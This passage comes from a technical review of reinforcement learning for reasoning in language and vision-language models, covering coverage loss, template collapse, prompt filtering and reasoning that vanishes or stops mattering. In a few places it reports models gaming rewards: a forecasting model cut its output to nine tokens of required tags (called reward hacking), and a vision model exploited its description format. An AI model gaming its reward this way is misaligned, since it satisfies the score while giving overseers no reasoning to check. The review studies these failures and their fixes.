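The curves do not always cross. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), they crossed on the AIME for a trained 7-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter version stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range tested. Both sizes gained coverage on a type of logic puzzle that the base models had probably seen less often in pretraining. The paper notes that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, which may explain some of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who found that the base model overtook DAPO-32B on the AIME.

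*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on which training stages come first. Applying it directly to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. However, the curves could still cross beyond 32 attempts, as many did in the original study.

The clearest exceptions are tasks in which the model acts, observes a result and acts again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts increased, across three training algorithms and several model families. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might let a model learn from experiences it could not generate alone. Feedback during an attempt can also make that attempt more likely to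 succeed.

Longer training is the most disputed way to expand what a model can solve. ProRL, a 2025 reinforcement learning recipe, combines many more training steps with a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, and its developers report that it makes more problems solvable. Verma considered a prolonged run but decided against it after a test on 30 problems. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 of them and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. Verma treats this result as decisive only for that training setup, which lacked ProRL's resets and range of tasks. If ProRL's gains hold up, those additions probably matter more than the number of steps, because coverage kept falling as ordinary training continued in the runs by Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues.

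## Reasoning that stops depending on the question

Accuracy and coverage describe a model's answers, but most reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning can stop depending on the question without the score falling. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied template collapse, in which the reasoning still varies from sample to sample but would suit almost any question, mainly in agents that act over several turns.

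One of their tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back. Suppose an agent faces the same board twice and writes these two (invented) pieces of reasoning:

- "I need to get the box to the target without trapping it, so I'll plan my pushes first and then move carefully."
- "Corners are the main danger here. I'll pick a safe side to push from, check the path, and go one step at a time."

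The texts share few words, but neither mentions anything specific to this board. Reasoning that depended on the board might read, "The box is two squares left of the target with a wall above it, so I'll walk round to its left side and push right twice." If the moves that follow happen to work, an outcome reward reinforces the generic text as strongly as it would board-specific reasoning.

### Variety within and between questions

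Information theory separates the two kinds of variety. Let $X$ be everything the model has read before it starts to reason, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity gives

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety of reasoning across all questions is the sum of the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the question, and $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety that remains once the question is fixed. Policy entropy, which trainers usually monitor, reflects only $H(Z \mid X)$.

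Wang and colleagues use the two terms to define four regimes. For a concrete case, suppose there are four equally likely questions and the model always writes one of a few fixed texts. The figures are in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options:

| Regime | What the model writes | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two texts for each question, used for no other | 1 | 2 | 3 |
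| Template collapse | The same two texts for every question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compressed reasoning | One text for each question, used for no other | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-entropy collapse | One text for every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could move from diverse reasoning to template collapse without any change in its within-question entropy. Entropy can also give a false alarm, because it falls to zero under compressed reasoning.

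Mutual information can reveal that reasoning has become generic, but a high value does not show that the reasoning is sound or that the model uses it. The maximum here is 2 bits, which is enough to identify one of four questions, and a model that copied out the question and then rambled would reach it.

### Matching each trace to its prompt

Exact mutual information is out of reach for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. The trainer already has a batch of $P$ prompts with several reasoning traces for each. It places every finished trace after every prompt in the batch and computes how probable the model finds the text there. The model writes nothing new during the test. For trace $k$ from prompt $i$, placed after prompt $j$, the score is

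$$L_{i,k,j} = \log p(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that get their highest score from their own prompt. If the reasoning is pure template, no prompt has an advantage and retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for a batch of $P$ prompts. Chance is 1.56% with 64 prompts, but it was 12.5% in the main experiments, which used eight prompts per batch.

A second estimate records the size of the advantage. It compares the trace's score under its own prompt with its score under an even mixture of all the prompts:

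$$L_{i,k,i} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)$$

These invented scores for two traces in a batch of four prompts show how both estimates work:

| Trace | Own prompt | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Best match | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | −60.0 | −75.0 | −80.0 | −90.0 | Own prompt | 1.39 |
| Template | −60.0 | −60.3 | −59.8 | −60.1 | Prompt 3 | 0.03 |

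The specific trace reaches the maximum, $\log 4$ or 1.39. Wang and colleagues usually divide the advantage by the number of tokens and then by a running estimate of the spread between traces. Dividing by length changes the maximum to $\log P$ divided by the length, so it can rise simply because the reasoning gets shorter. Both estimates also depend on the batch. If a batch mixed algebra with geography, topic words would be enough to match traces to prompts, but matching is harder with eight similar puzzle boards.

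Most experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of eight prompts per step. In the ordinary runs, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while within-question entropy stayed high. Some runs with low input dependence followed the required output format almost perfectly, so checking the format did not help detect the problem.

### When every rollout scores alike

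Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all rollouts get similar rewards. They divide each update into a task gradient, which comes from differences in reward, and a regularisation gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. For a prompt $x$, they prove that

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid X=x)}\;\cdot C$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ reflects how sensitive the probabilities of the rollouts are to the model's parameters. With rewards of 0 or 1, the square root is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.22 when it succeeds 5% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus ignore the reward, so they keep pushing even when the task gradient has vanished. When the team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew from group to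 group and the regularisation gradient stayed flat.

An entropy bonus can feed template collapse as well as hide it. Rearranging the identity gives the change in input dependence:

$$\Delta I(X;Z) = \Delta H(Z) - \Delta H(Z \mid X)$$

Suppose the model with diverse reasoning in the table above receives an entropy bonus. Its within-question entropy rises from 1 bit to 2, but its total entropy rises only from 3 to 3.5, so input dependence falls from 2 bits to 1.5. The bonus rewards variety within each prompt but not differences between prompts, so the model can easily earn it with stock phrases that fit any prompt. Wang and colleagues also prove that a model which draws a share $\alpha$ of its reasoning from a common pool keeps at most $1-\alpha$ of its original mutual information. A developer who adds a bonus to stop entropy from declining could see entropy recover while the reasoning becomes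 more generic.

The account is weaker for the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a reference model whose own reasoning may depend on the question. Under another theorem in *RAGEN-2*, a policy close enough to the reference model has similar mutual information, so a strong penalty should preserve input dependence at the reference model's level. Consistent with this, input dependence fell sharply in the ordinary training runs but stayed stable in runs with added KL or entropy regularisation. In a separate comparison, changing the strength of either term affected entropy much more than input dependence. The experiments therefore don't establish that regularisation causes the reasoning to stop depending on the question.

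Noise in the task gradient is another possible cause. Prompts with almost no reward variance still produced sizeable task gradients, although these carried little useful information. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most of these runs, a separate network estimates the baseline, and its errors can create advantages even when every rollout has the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small random differences on prompts where the variance is low but not zero.

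### Training on one quarter of the prompts

The most direct test of the role of reward variance used Sokoban. At each step, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by the variance of their rewards and split them into quarters. They trained four separate models, each on one quarter only:

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Input dependence (estimate) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
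| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success roughly halves between the upper and lower quarters. Wang and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of input dependence, but success was 0.3 points higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. Entropy would have been a poor guide, because it was nearly as high in the quarter with the lowest input dependence as in the one with the highest.

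This is good evidence that reward variance affects both outcomes. It doesn't show that input dependence causes success, because prompts with varied rewards also give the model more to learn about the task. Generic reasoning could be a result of poor learning rather than its cause.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering (SNR is signal-to-noise ratio), leaves low-variance prompts out of the update. The trainer ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the fewest top prompts whose variances add up to at least a chosen share of the total, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the total is 13 and the target is 11.7. The top three add up to 12, so the trainer updates on only those three. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept 3.2 of the eight prompts on average. It keeps fewer as training goes on and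 more prompts give uniform rewards.

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without the filter on Sokoban and three other tasks. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a slippery grid, in MetaMathQA it answers mathematics questions, and in Countdown it combines given numbers to reach a target. Each cell gives the best success rate without filtering, then with it:

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
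|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
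| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text input | 53.0% → 59.0% | 16.0% → 69.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, image input | 65.0% → 77.0% | 19.5% → 79.0% | – | – |

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Across all 40 comparisons, which include more models and algorithms, filtering raised the best score in 30, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two. Most of the decreases were under one point.

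Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which can read images, gained the most. Its success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0% with pictures of the FrozenLake grid as input. It gained almost as much when it received the grid as text, so the benefit was not specific to images. These scores don't directly measure whether the reasoning described the picture correctly. Some image-reading agents have a related failure called thought collapse.

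The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. In another experiment with the same model, also using eight prompts with 16 rollouts each, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%, an 8-point gain compared with 16 points in the table. In that same experiment, the model also reached 23.6% without any filter when the 128 rollouts came from 128 different prompts. So a developer might get some of the benefit by training on more prompts at each step. Filtering still helped when the batch had 32 or 64 prompts, and it shortened each training step by 26–41% because fewer rollouts entered the update.

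The filter works only when rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. It was 0.33 in a FrozenLake run with GRPO, where filtering lowered performance by five points because it discarded prompts about as useful as those it kept. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold for the ratio.

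High variance is also misleading when it comes from chance. If chance events are independent of what the model does, reward variance is the sum of the variance from the model's choices and the variance from chance, and the filter uses only the total. A prompt with 0.04 from choices and 0.20 from chance would rank above one with 0.10 from choices and none from chance. The team tested this by making FrozenLake's moves increasingly random. Filtering had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the gap closed at 80–100%. As randomness increased, input dependence fell and entropy rose.

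The filter may also reduce coverage. It tends to drop prompts on which every rollout fails, which are the problems that Bayesian Boundary Gating weights most heavily. Wang and colleagues measured success rates rather than pass@k, and they warn that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration. An agent could therefore keep its reasoning tied to the question and still lose the ability to solve some rare, hard problems.

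### How well input dependence predicts success

Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the best mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Input dependence was the better predictor, but a modest one, corresponding to about 15% of the variation in rank. The entropy correlations are close enough to zero to suggest that entropy had little predictive value either way, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it points in the wrong direction.

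Some individual runs go against the overall pattern. These Sokoban results come from a comparison of filtering rules, with retrieval accuracy measured when success was at its peak:

| Filtering rule | Success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Top prompts with 90% of the variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Prompts with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
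| Selection by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy of the four, and the least successful had the highest. In another test, the trainer kept every prompt but only half the rollouts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the estimate of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A developer who chose checkpoints by input dependence alone would sometimes pick a less successful one.

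Even in the unfiltered run in the table, 54% of traces were matched to the right prompt at the run's peak, far above the 12.5% expected by chance with eight prompts, so the reasoning had not become fully generic at that point. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most had about 3 billion, so it is unclear how often the same drift occurs in much larger systems.

### When the reasoning disappears

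Template collapse still leaves an evaluator plenty of text to examine, but in other runs the text shrinks or disappears. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The reward was +3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus up to one point for including the reasoning tags and the answer label.

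One run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with no earlier training on examples of reasoning. Late in training, after about 23,000 steps, its outputs suddenly became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required tags and the prediction, and stayed at that length. The model had stopped writing out its reasoning, but the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level, so a reward chart would have shown only a brief drop.

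Mule and colleagues compared this run with three others. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%:

| Training | Written reasoning | Main test | Other research fields | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on answers only | None | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| DAPO only | None after the collapse | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
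| Reasoning examples, then DAPO | Coherent | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | Short and superficial | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

The coherent reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. The run with superficial reasoning did best on both tests other than the main one, although its reasoning sometimes favored an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues call the nine-token outcome reward hacking. That is fair if the purpose was to obtain explanations, but the predictions held up on new pairs of ideas, so the answers still depended on the question even without any reasoning.

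Mule and colleagues penalised responses under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, but this did not bring the reasoning back. The model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Starting from a small set of reasoning examples worked better, at least with DAPO.

Some tasks may not need written reasoning. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), small models learned to read several candidate solutions to a problem and produce a final answer. The reasoning shortened quickly during training, and the models often just repeated the placeholder text from their instructions. Training without any reasoning lowered accuracy only slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model got 93.3% of school mathematics problems right, and in 87.7% of all cases it did so by copying an answer already among the candidates.

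### Whether the model uses what it writes

Even detailed, specific reasoning may have no effect on the answer. To test this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how the probability of the model's final answer changed (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). If the answer is already likely after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning has little causal importance. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the remaining text to another model, with and without the question. If that model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning is sufficient on its own. A generic template should fail this test, because it doesn't contain the information needed to work out a particular answer.

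Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 reasoning tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. To test whether the reasoning had helped, they also trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended low, direct answering did about as well, and was five points ahead on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was ahead by 18 points. Losing the reasoning therefore lowers accuracy on some tasks but not others, and the final score of a single run is not enough to tell which. In either case, the reasoning becomes less useful to a reader who relies on it to check the answer.

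Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy was also higher. The second remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could raise its sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, they also scored the text with every paraphrase of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

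### Runs that kept long, varied reasoning

The choice of reward can determine whether a model keeps reasoning. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary questions and answers without an automatic checker. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is based on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. An existing method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Most of these tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so they dominate the average.

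Suppose an answer has nine easy tokens and one hard one. With no reasoning, the easy tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the hard one has 0.10. Useful reasoning raises the hard token to 0.60 but slightly disturbs the easy ones, which drop to 0.93:

| Reasoning | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.787 |
| Useful | 0.897 | 0.890 |

The ordinary average gives a higher reward to the empty reasoning, while the geometric mean, which one improbable token can lower sharply, gives a higher reward to the useful reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* tests the geometric mean and other formulas that give extra weight to difficult tokens.

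On two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, RLPR soon produced short, repetitive reasoning that an automated judge rated poorly. The new rewards kept the reasoning long and varied, and its rated quality held steady or improved. With the larger model, the best of the new rewards averaged 56.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for RLPR and 46.0 for supervised training on the answers. RLPR's average score alone would therefore have looked like a success, even though its reasoning had collapsed. With the smaller model, RLPR scored slightly below supervised training.

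Length and variety are imperfect signs of good reasoning. In *RAGEN-2*, reasoning became shorter in all eight plotted runs, including a Sokoban run with the variance filter. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite trend in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. As accuracy rose, the model checked more before it reached the right answer, which was probably useful, but it also repeated and rechecked the answer more often afterwards.

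Researchers can examine reasoning more closely in puzzles, because each line of reasoning consists of explicit moves that they can arrange as a search tree. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the model's reasoning improved during reinforcement learning, and it considered more alternatives at each point. But it did not look further ahead, and it still struggled with solutions of more than five moves. On harder puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had been absent before, but also reinforced some wrong ones.

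Reasoning can disappear without reinforcement learning too. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on examples without reasoning can quickly stop a reasoning model from producing complete traces, and that final-answer accuracy largely fails to reflect the change. Excluding parts of the output from the training loss preserved much of the reasoning, in some cases as well as training on a teacher model's traces did.

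## Narrowing in models that reason about images

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and converts them into vectors called visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the question. Developers train these models with much the same algorithms and rewards as text-only models, and some of the same problems appear. For example, Yue and colleagues found that pass@k fell on visual mathematics.

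With a picture in the prompt, reasoning can also stop depending on the picture. If $V$ is the picture, $Q$ the question and $Z$ the reasoning, input dependence has two parts:

$$I(V,Q;Z) = I(Q;Z) + I(V;Z \mid Q)$$

The first part measures how much the reasoning depends on the question, and the second how much it depends on the picture once the question is known. Asked which bar in a chart is tallest, a model might write, "I need to compare the heights of the bars and choose the largest." This fits the question but would suit any bar chart. The matching test that Wang and colleagues used in *RAGEN-2* could still pair this text with its prompt, as long as no other prompt in the batch contained the same question.

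### Fewer strategies for each problem

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, compared publicly available reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL base models they came from. They measured depth by pass@1 and breadth by pass@4. To measure variety directly, they converted the reasoning in each response into an embedding and averaged the cosine distance between every pair of responses. The table shows average accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters on six mathematical and three general benchmarks. The last row is the researchers' own model:

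| Model | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, four attempts | General, one attempt | General, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 40.1% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 46.1% | 50.7% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 47.2% | 51.5% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| Vision-R1 | 49.1% | 52.8% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| MUPO-Thinker | 51.6% | 58.8% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

The first three trained models beat the base model when each model gets one attempt but lose to it when each gets four. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 had supervised training before reinforcement learning, which might partly explain why they lose, but VLAA-Thinker was trained with reinforcement learning alone and shows the same pattern.

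The base model overtakes the trained ones within four attempts, whereas in text-only mathematics this usually took tens or hundreds. One reason may be lucky guesses, which favour the model with more varied answers. LogicVista, one of the six mathematical benchmarks, is multiple-choice, and four random guesses among four options include the right one 68% of the time. Yue and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their visual tests. However, the best trained model was still about a point ahead after four attempts on MathVerse and Geometry3K.

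Individual examples show a loss of strategies. On one geometry problem, Vision-R1 always set up equations and made mistakes solving them, while the base model sometimes found the answer by checking candidate values. When asked to count many objects, Vision-R1 went through them one by one, but the base model sometimes reached the answer faster by elimination.

To find out when variety disappears, Tian and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base models with GRPO and sampled ten responses per validation question at each step. The average embedding distance between responses fell sharply in the first 20 steps. They plot only this distance for the GRPO runs, not the reward. The distance is also an imperfect measure of how many strategies a model uses, because responses become more alike when a model learns a required format. If the early fall does reflect lost strategies, stopping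 training early would help less here than it did in the text-only runs, where most of the decline in coverage came later.

### Multi-Group Policy Optimization

The remedy in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), compares each response only with others that take a similar approach. For each question, the trainer samples $N=15$ responses and clusters them by embedding into $K=3$ groups of at least three. It calculates advantages within each group, averages the resulting updates over the group, and multiplies that average by

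$$w_k = \frac{N}{K\,|G_k|}$$

where $|G_k|$ is the size of the group. Groups of nine, three and three get weights of 0.56, 1.67 and 1.67. After the averaging, each response in a small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group. Like inverse probability scaling, this offsets the head start of common outputs, but it acts on approaches instead of final answers. Correct responses also earn a bonus for their distance from the other groups, with a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training.

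Separate groups have a drawback. If every response in a group is wrong, none gets a negative advantage for being wrong, so the trainer does not discourage an approach that failed every time. If every response is correct and well formatted, only the diversity bonus differs between them. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on the bonus, so the bonus determines the whole advantage even at a weight of 0.1.

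MUPO-Thinker has the best single-attempt averages in the table and is the only trained model to beat the base model's averages with four attempts. With four attempts, it still trails the base model on three of the nine benchmarks. The other models were trained on different data, so a fairer test varies the number of groups in MUPO itself. MUPO with one group is equivalent to GRPO, and it averaged 51.9% on five benchmarks. The average was 54.3% with two groups, 55.4% with three and 55.0% with five. In this case, training that preserved more variety also improved held-out accuracy.

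### Thought collapse

In a more severe failure, the agent's reasoning loses variety and the agent doesn't get better at its task. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train agents based on LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, and rewarded only the results of their actions. In the card game Points24, the agent sees four playing cards and must build a formula equal to 24, adding one number or operator at a time. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses one for an illegal action or a wrong formula. In ALFWorld, a simulated home, the agent does chores such as cooling an apple in the fridge.

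The agent's reasoning in Points24 soon became repetitive, incomplete and unrelated to the cards. At two checkpoints, it wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" and played 10 regardless of the cards. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. Neither training for twice as long nor using a 13-billion-parameter model prevented it. Unlike template collapse, thought collapse also removes variety between samples for the same prompt, so it is closer to low-entropy collapse.

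The table gives success rates for the two difficult tasks and three simpler card games. The ALFWorld figures for the trained agents are their peaks during training:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With corrected reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| ALFWorld | 6% | 4% | 17% |
| Number line | 59.5% | 90.5% | 100% |
| EZPoints | 39.0% | 48.0% | 94.5% |
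| Blackjack | 25.5% | 40.1% | 41.3% |

Diversity fell in this experiment without a lasting gain in reward, so a developer watching the reward would have known that something was wrong. The average return on Points24 was −15.30 before outcome-only training and −12.95 after it. In ALFWorld, both returns and success rates declined during training.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to a reward that does not depend on the agent's reasoning. But the reward did not depend on reasoning in the simpler games either, and there success rose and collapse was rare, so difficulty must also matter. An agent that wins 3% of its games gets plenty of penalties but very few examples of what works.

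In their remedy, guided thought reinforcement, GPT-4o checks each piece of the agent's reasoning against the picture and corrects it where necessary, with help from a program that finds valid formulas. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning while PPO trains its actions. An agent trained only by imitation scored 11.0% on Points24, so imitation accounts for more than half the gain. GPT-4o with the same program scored 13.5%, less than the agent trained with both methods. When the researchers phased out imitation during training, the agent did worse and its reasoning showed signs of collapsing again.

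### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning about images often becomes shorter during reinforcement learning even as accuracy improves. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, credit this observation to *Visionary-R1* by Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025). Several other projects report it as well:

- With the robot-control model in *VLA-Thinker* (2026), the training reward for success rose from about 0.82 to 0.96 while responses got shorter.
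- In *SFT or RL?* (2025), training with GRPO alone produced the shortest responses, the highest reward and the best benchmark results of the methods compared.
- In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), reward and validation accuracy both rose as the average response shrank, although the method was designed to save tokens.

In *OpenVLThinker* (2025), by contrast, longer responses accompanied higher held-out accuracy, and in *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) responses kept growing unless the trainer penalised length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding longer or shorter correct responses changed response length considerably but accuracy only slightly. Length is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

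Short reasoning is a problem when it is uninformative. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 272,600 visual questions, and the model learned to write brief reasoning that contained little information but was often enough for the easy questions. Its average accuracy on four held-out benchmarks stayed at 53.8%, with gains of 0.3 to 1.9 points on three and a loss of 3.5 points on the fourth. Asked in one test example how many p-values in a table were below 0.50, the model restated the task without reading any values from the table.

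*Visionary-R1* addresses this by making the model describe the picture before reasoning about it. The description earns a reward if the model's language part can answer the question from it alone, much like the sufficiency test that Yu and colleagues applied to written reasoning. The method raised the average score on the four benchmarks to 61.2%.

The model could exploit this format too. Under a weak, constant KL penalty, it wrote a short piece of reasoning in place of the description and left the reasoning section empty. A penalty five times as strong led to long, meaningless output partway through training. Starting with the stronger penalty and gradually reducing it avoided both problems.

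In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on segmentation, the task of marking the part of a picture that a phrase describes. The reward encouraged the model to write out its reasoning, but the text still shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen, and often to almost nothing. Phan and colleagues concluded that explicit reasoning was unnecessary for this task.

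### Losing sight of the picture

Long reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian and colleagues interrupted R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 at successive points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak.

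GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's errors as mistakes in reading the picture and 33% as mistakes in logic. Vision-R1 had correctly answered many of the questions in the first group when its reasoning was interrupted earlier. This measure is loose, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because a correct answer at any one of several interruptions counted, which gives lucky guesses more chances.

They also found that the share of attention going to visual tokens fell to almost nothing as a response went on. Some decline is automatic. A model that spread its attention evenly over 500 visual tokens and 100 question tokens would give the image 83% of it at the start and 59% after 250 tokens of reasoning. Showing the image again is a better test of whether the model needs it. Inserting the image at four points in the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning.

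These results describe what happens within one response from a model that has already finished training. They don't show that reinforcement learning weakened the model's use of the picture, which would require the same test on the base model. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the picture, VLAA-Thinker scores below its base model in the 2025 paper (49.7% versus 54.9%) but above it in the 2026 paper from the same group (66.1% versus 59.2%).

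Tian and colleagues propose a remedy, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization, that measures perception during training. It stops the model's reasoning at 20 random points and has the model judge whether a simple claim about the picture is true. Correct judgements earn a bonus only if the final answer is also right. The score on these claims dropped sharply early in training before recovering. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rewards for accuracy and format dominated at first. The finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for Vision-R1.

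### Forgotten skills

A model can also become less accurate on tasks outside its training. This is called forgetting, and it differs from narrowing, which is a loss of variety in the model's answers to one question. A model could forget how to segment images and still solve geometry problems in many ways, or it could settle on one geometry method and still segment images as well as before.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems for 500 steps without a KL penalty. They compared this with two runs that also included general data such as segmentation and text recognition. One weighted all the training objectives equally, and the other, RECAP, adjusted the weights during training:

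| Benchmark | Base model | Reasoning data only | Mixed data, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (segmentation) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

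Reasoning-only training reduced the segmentation score by 7.5 points, and the 2026 version of the paper by Phan and colleagues shows that 4.1 of those points were lost in the first 100 steps. The forgetting was selective, because scores rose on seven of the nine benchmarks tested, including general ones. All of these scores are held-out, and the reward for reasoning problems would not have shown the drop in segmentation.

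A KL penalty may not prevent this kind of loss, because the trainer calculates it on the training prompts, and the model can still change on others. Mixing in general data was enough to restore the segmentation score. RECAP gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or unstable, but the differences in weight are small late in training. At the default setting, an objective with an instability score of 0.3 gets only 6% more weight than one that has settled completely.

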